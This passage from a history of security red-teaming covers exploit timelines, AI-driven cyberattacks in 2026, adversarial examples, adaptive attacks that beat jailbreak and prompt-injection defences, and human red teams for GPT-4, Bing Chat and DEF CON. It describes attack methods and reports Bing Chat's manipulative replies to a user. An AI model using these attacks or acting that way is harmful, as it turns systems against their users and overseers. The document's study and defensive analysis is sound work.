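| 2018 | 63 |
| 2020–21 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before the patch came out, though attacks on most of the flaws may still have begun after it. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 2, 5, 10 and 15 days after the patch, and a fifth 67 days before it. The average is (2 + 5 + 10 + 15 − 67) ÷ 5 = −7 days, yet for four of the five flaws a customer who patched within a day would have been safe.

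A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. Installing patches faster cannot protect its first victims, who need someone to find the flaw before the attackers do, or defences that limit the damage. The flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before the company issued patches in late July. Prompt patching could have stopped the three or more groups that exploited it afterwards.

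The Mandiant series covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Help Net Security reports that 10,740 flaws were disclosed in August 2026, about twice as many as in January, but that Google's researchers had seen attackers use only one in 431 of the year's new flaws. A company that tries to patch everything at once will therefore spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody exploits.

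Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 10.6 to 17.6. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which accounts for 3 of the 7 extra flaws a month. Attackers began to use the other 4 only after disclosure. That increase may have come from AI tools that help attackers work out what a patch repairs. Whether an organization is harmed by one of these flaws still depends on how quickly it is repaired.

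An AI agent working for defenders found one of the exploited flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven. Although the defenders had found the flaw early, attacks had already begun by the time customers who took a week to install the fix were protected.

Security vendors publish more dramatic numbers. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious flaws disclosed in 2025 that were exploited, up from 71 the year before. It also reports that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). The Zero Day Clock, a website started by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, shows the average time to exploitation falling from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

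The Clock's trend is partly an effect of how it counts. A flaw disclosed in 2021 has had five years to be exploited, and a late exploit raises the 2021 average. A flaw disclosed in the spring of 2026 can't yet have a delay of a year. Recent averages will look short for this reason alone, and they may rise as late exploits come in. Mandiant's figure for 2021 was also only about a month, far less than a year. Both series fall, but they don't reliably show by how much.

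### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. By autumn 2026, AI was doing much more of the attackers' work. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found a system exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using programs, originally designed for red-teaming, that direct AI agents through a break-in. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages the agency saw over human attackers without such tools: the programs work faster, search exhaustively, learn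 at once from failed attempts and cost little to run.

The NCSC also said none of the weaknesses these programs exploited was new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* mentions leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weakly protected connections between programs. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

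This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It supports the case for threat emulation, since a red team that had tried the familiar methods would have found these weaknesses. It also greatly weakens an old excuse for slow repairs. A forgotten password might once have sat unnoticed on a server for years, but the NCSC says an AI agent can now find it in minutes.

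The newest models can do more than these attackers have needed. In tests reported in early December, the UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

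Haigh advised organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. Few can do that by hand, and automation is riskier for them than for their attackers. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's David Chismon explains that automated testing before release is fairly safe because developers receive the findings and make the repairs. An AI agent that changes a live system might break it, and defenders, unlike attackers, have to keep the system running.

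## Defences for machine learning that fell to later attacks, 2013 to 2025

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by what they show. During training, a computer adjusts the classifier's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers mostly match the labels. Classifiers have a weakness that nobody can trace to a line of code, whereas a programmer who learns of a leaked password or a coding error can usually correct it.

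Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The classifier then labelled the photographs as ostriches. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples and found them by having a computer search for the smallest change that produced the wrong label.

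Random changes do much less damage than adversarial ones. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought the score to zero. Testers who tried only random noise would probably have missed the problem. Some of the adversarial images also fooled classifiers with a different design or different training images, so an attacker could practise on a substitute, as Karger and Schell had done with their second Multics machine.

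Attacks also worked on data other than images. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) easily got malicious PDF files past classifiers meant to catch them. Attacks also came to need little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a method that works out whether to brighten or darken each pixel, then changes them all at once by the same tiny amount. One classifier got 89.4% of the resulting images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

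### The advantage of moving second

In ordinary training, the computer looks for parameters that give a low average loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to the problem:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

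Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the loss and E is the average over inputs. *δ* is the attacker's change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes allowed, for example changing each pixel's value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For each input, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The defender picks the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

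The attacker's choice is inside the brackets because he makes it after the defender has chosen the parameters. The table uses an invented example to show how much this order matters, giving the percentage of attempts that succeed for each attack against each defence.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Defence B | 80 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
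| Defence C | 10 | 85 | 5 | 85 |
| Defence D | 40 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

Suppose only attacks 1 and 2 are known. Defence A looks excellent, because neither attack succeeds more than 10% of the time. Its designers publish it, and an attacker studies it and develops attack 3, which succeeds 90% of the time. Defence D has the lowest worst-case attack success rate, at 45%, but a designer who tested only against the known attacks would have rejected it in favour of A.

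If the attacker had to commit to an attack first, the defender could choose the right defence and hold the attacker's success rate to 5%. Moving second therefore raises that rate from 5% to at least 45%. The defender could also switch among A, B and C at random, which would hold every attack to 35% or less, but an attacker with five tries would then succeed at least once up to 88% of the time.

An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. A defence tested only against existing attacks has not faced any designed specifically to beat it. Real attackers can study a defence first, and cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how their systems work.

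### Three rounds of broken defences, 2017 to 2020

By 2017 many researchers had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the idea, all published within about a year. They attacked each method under up to three assumptions about what the attacker knew. The attacker either did not know that a detector existed, knew everything about it, or knew the method but had to train his own copy to practise on.

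Six of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked, five gave no protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to evade it, they succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

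The method that held up best ran each image through the classifier many times, switching off random parts of it, and rejected the image if the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out why, gave the attack a different goal and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. On colour photographs, the defence forced them to make changes five times as large, but people still couldn't see the changes.

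Combining defences helped little. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several weak defences together gave no significantly better protection than each one alone.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defence papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Strong attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. Seven of the nine defences worked by making this calculation fail, which stopped the usual search from finding adversarial examples but did not eliminate them.

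Athalye and his co-authors replaced the steps that blocked the calculation with similar ones that didn't, and averaged over any randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One of the seven resized and padded images at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye's group used such an attack to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

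These nine papers are better evidence than most cases in the history of red-teaming, because the researchers included every paper that met their criteria, whatever the outcome. Seven failures out of nine is therefore a real failure rate, though only for one conference in one year.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They also attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and got around every one. They had chosen them to show a variety of ideas, without knowing which would fail. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied, and all confirmed the results.

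The designers' own tests had failed for ordinary reasons:

- One team ran its attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and left out the kinds of attack most likely to work. It had reported 50% accuracy under attack, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0.16%.
- Another team used a separate detector for each label. Its test attack tried to fool all the wrong labels' detectors, although an attacker has to fool only one. Tramèr's group had thought this team had done everything right and expected the defence to hold, but a corrected attack cut its accuracy from 30% to 11%.
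- A third team left a step out of a standard attack when programming it. The defence used the same faulty code to decide which images to reject, and its accuracy fell to zero.
- A fourth defence relied on random numbers and mislabelled even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply submit the same image until it failed.

Tramèr's group also pointed out that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving a list of old attacks, even adaptive ones, is only a basic check. They concluded that each defence needs its own adaptive attacks, designed by hand.

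The attackers in these cases acted quickly. Carlini and Wagner broke detectors that were mostly less than a year old, and Athalye's group posted its results in February 2018, before the conference met. They were not strictly red teams, because nobody had appointed them. The designers were supposed to attack their own work before publishing it, but did so badly. A designer whose attack fails has a publishable defence and little reason to look for a mistake in the attack. The delay did little direct harm, since Tramèr's group did not believe that anyone had used the thirteen defences in practice.

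### Adversarial training

Athalye's group could not break the other two of the nine defences. Both used adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The stronger of the two came from Mądry's team, who attacked the classifier throughout its training. For each batch of images, the computer searches for the changes that would most increase the current classifier's errors. It then adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly, and repeats the search against the new parameters. Each attack is therefore chosen after the classifier's latest update, with a start delay of practically zero.

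The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry's team trained a classifier against the quick one-step attack, using fairly large changes to the images, it learned to resist that attack but not stronger ones. The team therefore used an attack that searched over several steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the search took seven steps for each batch, so training needed several times as much computation. The classifier also had to be larger than usual, because small ones could not learn the harder task and ended up giving every image the same label.

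Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. The same large design got 95.2% of them right after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after adversarial training. Under the strongest attack in the team's tests, the adversarially trained version got 45.8% right, still far better than the defences whose accuracy Athalye's group had reduced to zero.

By 2024 the best result had risen to 74%, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predicted that larger models and more data would slowly raise it to a ceiling of about 90%. From a small trial, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%. Some altered images no longer show the original object, so part of the shortfall from 100% is a fault in the test.

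Even these figures may be too favourable. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench, a public list of robust classifiers. RobustBench scores each model with the same four automated attacks. Tramèr's group had completely broken two defences that these attacks broke only in part. A model's score shows how well it withstood four strong attacks, and a better attack could lower it.

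Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. A classifier trained against slight changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a defined set can alter the classifier's answer. An attacker limited to those changes gains nothing by acting after the defender, because the proof already covers all of them.

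*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described a method that works with a classifier of any size. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and picks the label the classifier gives most often. If an attacker changes the original image slightly, the new noisy copies look much like the old ones, so a label that had a large majority will still be the most common.

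They measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose at least a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies get the winning label and no other label gets more than *p*<sub>B</sub>. Then no change smaller than *R* can alter the answer, where

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

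The strength of the noise is *σ*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, "dog" wins 90% of the copies and no other label gets more than 10%, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The computer estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The tester can make that chance as small as he likes by using more copies.

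Cohen's team tried this on ImageNet, a set of photographs with 1,000 possible labels:

| Size of change covered | Correct label, with a guarantee | Correct label on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A guarantee against larger changes requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate in ordinary use. The classifier also has to label many copies of every image. The guarantees cover only small changes. A change of size 1.0 can move 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Moving every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 levels, which people would hardly notice, is a change of about 12, four times the largest size in the table.

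The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker does something outside the set, such as turning the photograph on its side. The proofs about security kernels in the 1970s had the same limit.

### The same mistake with language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn the model against its user or developer. Researchers proposed many defences but usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

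In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences. They used programs that wrote candidate attacks, scored the results and improved the best ones, and they also ran an online contest for more than 500 people. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote that defences were being tested less well than in the study of adversarial examples a decade earlier.

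The defences used four kinds of method. Some added instructions to the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. As few as 1% of attacks from a standard list succeeded against two of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Other defences trained the model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, the success rate was 2% for the standard list and 96% for adaptive attacks. A third group used a separate model as a filter, and the most resistant filter let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

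The fourth group of defences relied on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One of them, MELON, ran the model a second time with a different request and raised an alarm if the model took the same actions both times. Nasr and colleagues got past it 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked and 76% of the time without using any such knowledge, so keeping the method secret helped only a little.

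The contestants together broke every task in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because a task counted as broken if any one of hundreds of contestants succeeded. But it shows that a defence can survive a good automated attack and still be weak.

The researchers used a lot of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken but not how much that would cost a criminal. They argued that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. A company might still want a filter that takes attackers a day to beat, and the researchers agreed that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

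This time some of the attackers were closer to the builders. The 2026 USENIX Security programme lists employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Nasr and colleagues. One of the defences they broke was Model Armor, a commercial Google product.

### Why the two answers do not cover language

For images, the defender can define the set *S* of allowed changes. Someone attacking a language model can write anything, so there is no obvious set to train against or prove a bound for. The correct answer *y* is also unclear, because people disagree about which replies are harmful. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that research on attacks and defences for language models is making no progress, adds that these problems are harder to define and solve, and results are harder to evaluate.

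Adversarial training needs a strong attacker that can run constantly during training. With images, a computer can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Even a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on a language model's reply. Automated attacks are therefore slower and less reliable on language models than on image models, and a model trained against a weak attacker learns to resist only weak attacks. Developers have since built stronger attackers for training.

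Certificates have a similar difficulty, because the noise in Cohen's method has no direct equivalent for words (*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, 2026). SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because attacks become less successful gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability, which gives a weaker but more believable guarantee. Neither guarantee would cover an attacker who completely rewords the request.

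Research published in 2026 has mostly confirmed what Nasr's group found. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's detectors for its own models, cites their result and calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small open model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points. These gaps are much smaller than in the 2025 results, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks.

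One simple defence held in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), in which an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. The attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but a check in ordinary program code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This does not prove the check is secure, since a cleverer attacker might get the model to disguise a secret so that the check misses it. The method also suits this task unusually well, because a developer can list the exact secrets to look for but could not list every harmful piece of advice.

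## Human red teams for chatbots, 2018 to 2024

Nobody can list every harmful piece of advice a chatbot might give, partly because nobody decides in advance what a chatbot will be able to do. The designers of a payroll program decide what it will do, so a tester can review their plan before anyone writes code. A language model learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text, and its developers discover most of its abilities afterwards by trying it out.

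Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not when the model will acquire a particular skill. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little warning that the full model could add, and a dangerous skill could appear just as suddenly.

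An ability can also go unnoticed after training. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, adapted GPT-3 to tell fantasy stories, but players found they could steer it to any subject and so use the whole model. A tester who checked only whether the game told fantasy stories safely would have missed this.

Joint Forces Command had wanted red teams to start before it committed large sums to an idea. A team looking for a language model's unknown abilities can't start that early, because it needs a trained model, and by then the developer has paid for the training. Even a trained model may not be ready for testers. Outside experts had trouble using the raw version of GPT-4 to look for harmful behaviour, and needed a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

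### Microsoft's team and Anthropic's crowdworkers

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. It grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool classifiers. Its founder wrote in SC Media that the team has since attacked more than 100 generative AI applications, including every flagship version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. OpenAI began using outside red teams in 2022 with its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

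Anthropic ran the largest early experiment on language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Each worker chatted with an assistant, usually for one to four exchanges, and tried to make it say something harmful. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a separate model that scored how harmless a reply was. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

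The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which they had been given. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of model | How it worked | Result by size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Saw one sample conversation | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Saw 14 samples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear trend, and little better than plain |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies, of which the worker saw the two that scored as least harmful | Hard to attack at every size |
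| Reinforcement learning | Received further training to write replies that scored well | Harder to attack as size increased |

Prompting a model with sample conversations made almost no difference to its safety when people could adapt their attacks. This surprised the researchers, because their earlier tests on fixed lists of prompts had suggested that the conversations made a model much safer.

The best-known finding, that reinforcement learning worked better in larger models, is less certain than it looks in the table. It appears in the scores from Anthropic's scoring model, but the workers' own ratings show no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained the reinforcement-learning models to get high scores from that same scoring model, so part of the improvement may only mean that larger models got better at scoring well on it. People also didn't agree well on what counted as a success.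 When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement with the original workers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Anthropic's dataset of 38,961 attacks still had large gaps. About 50 people carried out 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers by the batch, and some filled in a template, asking for an insult for one group after another. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included a good deal of Python. Anthropic's own staff found that a model would produce abuse if asked to play a malevolent character, but that attack does not appear in the data either. Role-play later became one of the most common jailbreaks.

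This red team was early in that it worked before Anthropic had released a chatbot, and Anthropic used its attacks on the prompted model to build the two safer types.

Attacks have since become much faster to produce. Researchers at DeepMind had already used one language model to write attacks on another in 2022. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes one person who used an AI agent to run 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours. At that rate, 38,961 attacks would take about 170 hours. But the agent combined known techniques to pursue 68 stated goals, so it might not have filled the gaps the crowdworkers left.

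### Six months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it the same month. It had already tested some earlier versions before training ended, so red-teaming began soon after there was a model to test. The experts included specialists in chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts their number at more than 50, while *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI belongs to, gives 41. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, after what it described as six months of safety work.

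One of the experts was Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. He told the Financial Times (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023) that he had used GPT-4, with add-ons that let it consult scientific papers, to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon.

OpenAI responded to findings like this by collecting extra training data on requests for dangerous chemicals. When an expert asked for help making one with kitchen supplies, the early version of the model wrote out the steps and the released version refused. OpenAI also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade the model's replies against written rules during training. The model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, since the early version had been too cautious, refusing, for example, to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. Some of the prompts used in this training came from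 the red team.

The experts found real flaws, and OpenAI made changes before it released GPT-4 under its own name. It is harder to tell how much difference the red team made. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but that figure compares two different models and doesn't isolate the red team's contribution.

Some repairs were incomplete. When asked to express hatred of Jews in a way that Twitter would not remove, the early version suggested euphemisms, and the released version wrote a sentence expressing strong dislike of people who follow Judaism. OpenAI also acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. Its staff had tested similar versions earlier, but they attacked the final version on 10 March, four days before the release, which left enough time to cancel the launch but not to do much retraining.

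OpenAI's choice of experts also affected which risks they looked for. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI thought its way of finding them favoured risks that already worried academics and AI companies.

### Bing Chat's first week

Members of the public had been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks by the time OpenAI released it. Microsoft had built the model into a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and opened a limited preview on 7 February 2023.

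Microsoft had tested the chatbot before its release, and says the team spent hundreds of hours on it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the company's first work on GPT-4 to late summer 2022, while the Frontier Model Forum gives October. More than 20 Microsoft experts attacked the raw model without Microsoft's safeguards. As the chatbot was "becoming mature", more than 50 attacked the whole product in weekly rounds and passed what they found to the people working on safeguards.

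The public found a serious problem in about a week. On 15 February the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the chatbot's strange replies under a headline quoting one of them, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first" (Willison (2023), in *Bing*). The next day the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

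In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days, Microsoft reported that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, which also tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft wrote that it "didn't fully envision" how people were using the chatbot for entertainment and general curiosity as well as search. On 17 February, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, it announced limits of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per user per day. Microsoft kept the repair delay very short by removing long conversations rather than making them safe. It later raised the limits in steps.

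Microsoft argued that a product like this can't be developed only in the laboratory, because users have millions of different kinds of conversations. The argument holds for rare faults, which a red team is likely to miss. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that shows up about once in 5,000 hours of use. A red team that spends 500 hours on the chatbot has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If 100,000 people then use the chatbot for half an hour each, they will see it about ten times.

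But long conversations were not that rare. About 1% of Bing's chats had 50 or more messages, so a random sample of 300 chats would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The testers had enough time to try long conversations if somebody thought of it. Microsoft did not explain in its posts and reports whether anyone did, or whether the testers saw the behaviour and thought it tolerable. The company had reason to expect trouble, because in 2016 it had shut down another chatbot, Tay, within a day of launch after users got it to post racist messages.

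Microsoft also automated some of its testing to produce far more conversations than people could hold themselves. Its experts wrote outlines of conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the harmful replies. This method can measure how often a known problem occurs, but it won't test a kind of conversation that no expert has thought of, such as a two-hour one about love. The team added new cases as preview users found them.

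Bing Chat is a clear case of late discovery. Microsoft had an established AI red team and months of access to the model, but people outside the company still exposed the fault first. The team's founder now says its members play everyday users as well as attackers, a kind of testing that might have caught the fault.

### The public event at DEF CON

Inviting the public is one way to get more testers. In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, held a two-and-a-half-day contest in which visitors attacked eight language models. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability, according to NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers*. Alan Mislove of the White House science office called the contest the first public assessment of its kind (Mislove, 2023, in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*).

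Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that the 2,244 participants had 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges. The organisers deliberately brought in people whom AI companies seldom hire as testers, including 220 community college students. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes how one participant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. The organisers later reported that successful attacks were often hard to tell apart from ordinary requests, such as asking a model to play a role.

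That finding is useful for anyone designing a filter, but the event was small as a measurement of the models. The 17,469 conversations, spread evenly over eight models and 21 challenges, come to about 104 for each combination. Even if none of the 104 attempts at one challenge had succeeded against a model, the rule of three would at best put its failure rate on that challenge below about 3%.

The full report came out in early April 2024, nearly eight months after the event. According to the summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, the companies received the report in advance, so they may have made repairs before its public release. By April, several of the companies had released newer models. In *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), the organisers warned that public red-teaming can't replace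 other safeguards. They had tested only text, while image, audio and video models were creating risks of their own.

In the 2024 contest, a single jailbreak was no longer enough. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a grand prize winner, explains that participants had to find flaws missing from the developer's published description of the model. That description gave them a standard to test the model's behaviour against.

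### The charge of security theatre

Governments began to rely on red-teaming before anyone had agreed on what it involved. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned it eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, but did not specify who should do the testing or what should happen as a result. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

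*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including the tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, Anthropic's crowdworker experiment and the DEF CON event. It found no consensus on what a red team should attack, how it should work or what it should publish. The organisers had released examples of the harmful replies in only half of the cases. The paper accepted that red-teaming may help companies fix their products privately, but said that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much.

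They relied on what the companies had disclosed, as they acknowledged, so their study is better evidence of poor reporting than of poor testing. But their point about scope holds up. Organisers often set a broad goal in the hope of finding many kinds of harm, but testers with little time keep returning to methods that already work. A narrow goal lets testers examine one danger thoroughly but reveals almost nothing about the others. In 2023, for example, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to see whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. It first defined the threats it was worried about and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, then taught the experts how to jailbreak the model.

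Feffer's group proposed questions for organisers to answer. Before the test, organisers should state which version of the model the team will attack and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should record what the exercise cost, who is responsible for the repairs and how anyone will check that the repairs work.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, released further guidance in October, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which has eight phases from planning to repair. A manual can make procedures more consistent, but results may still vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which the outcome depended on who was on the team, what instructions they received, how many rounds of attack they ran and what tools the model could use.

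Other critics doubt that any amount of standardisation would be enough. *Comparison requires valid measurement* quotes researchers who drew on the DEF CON event to argue that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" of AI in society. A tester in a conference hall can check whether a chatbot will write a biased reference for a job applicant, but it is much harder to find out there what happens when thousands of employers use it.

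### Red-teaming from the start

In 2025 researchers at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, observed that participants in public red-teaming events judge only systems that companies have already built. A participant can report that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but nobody asks them whether a clinic should use one.

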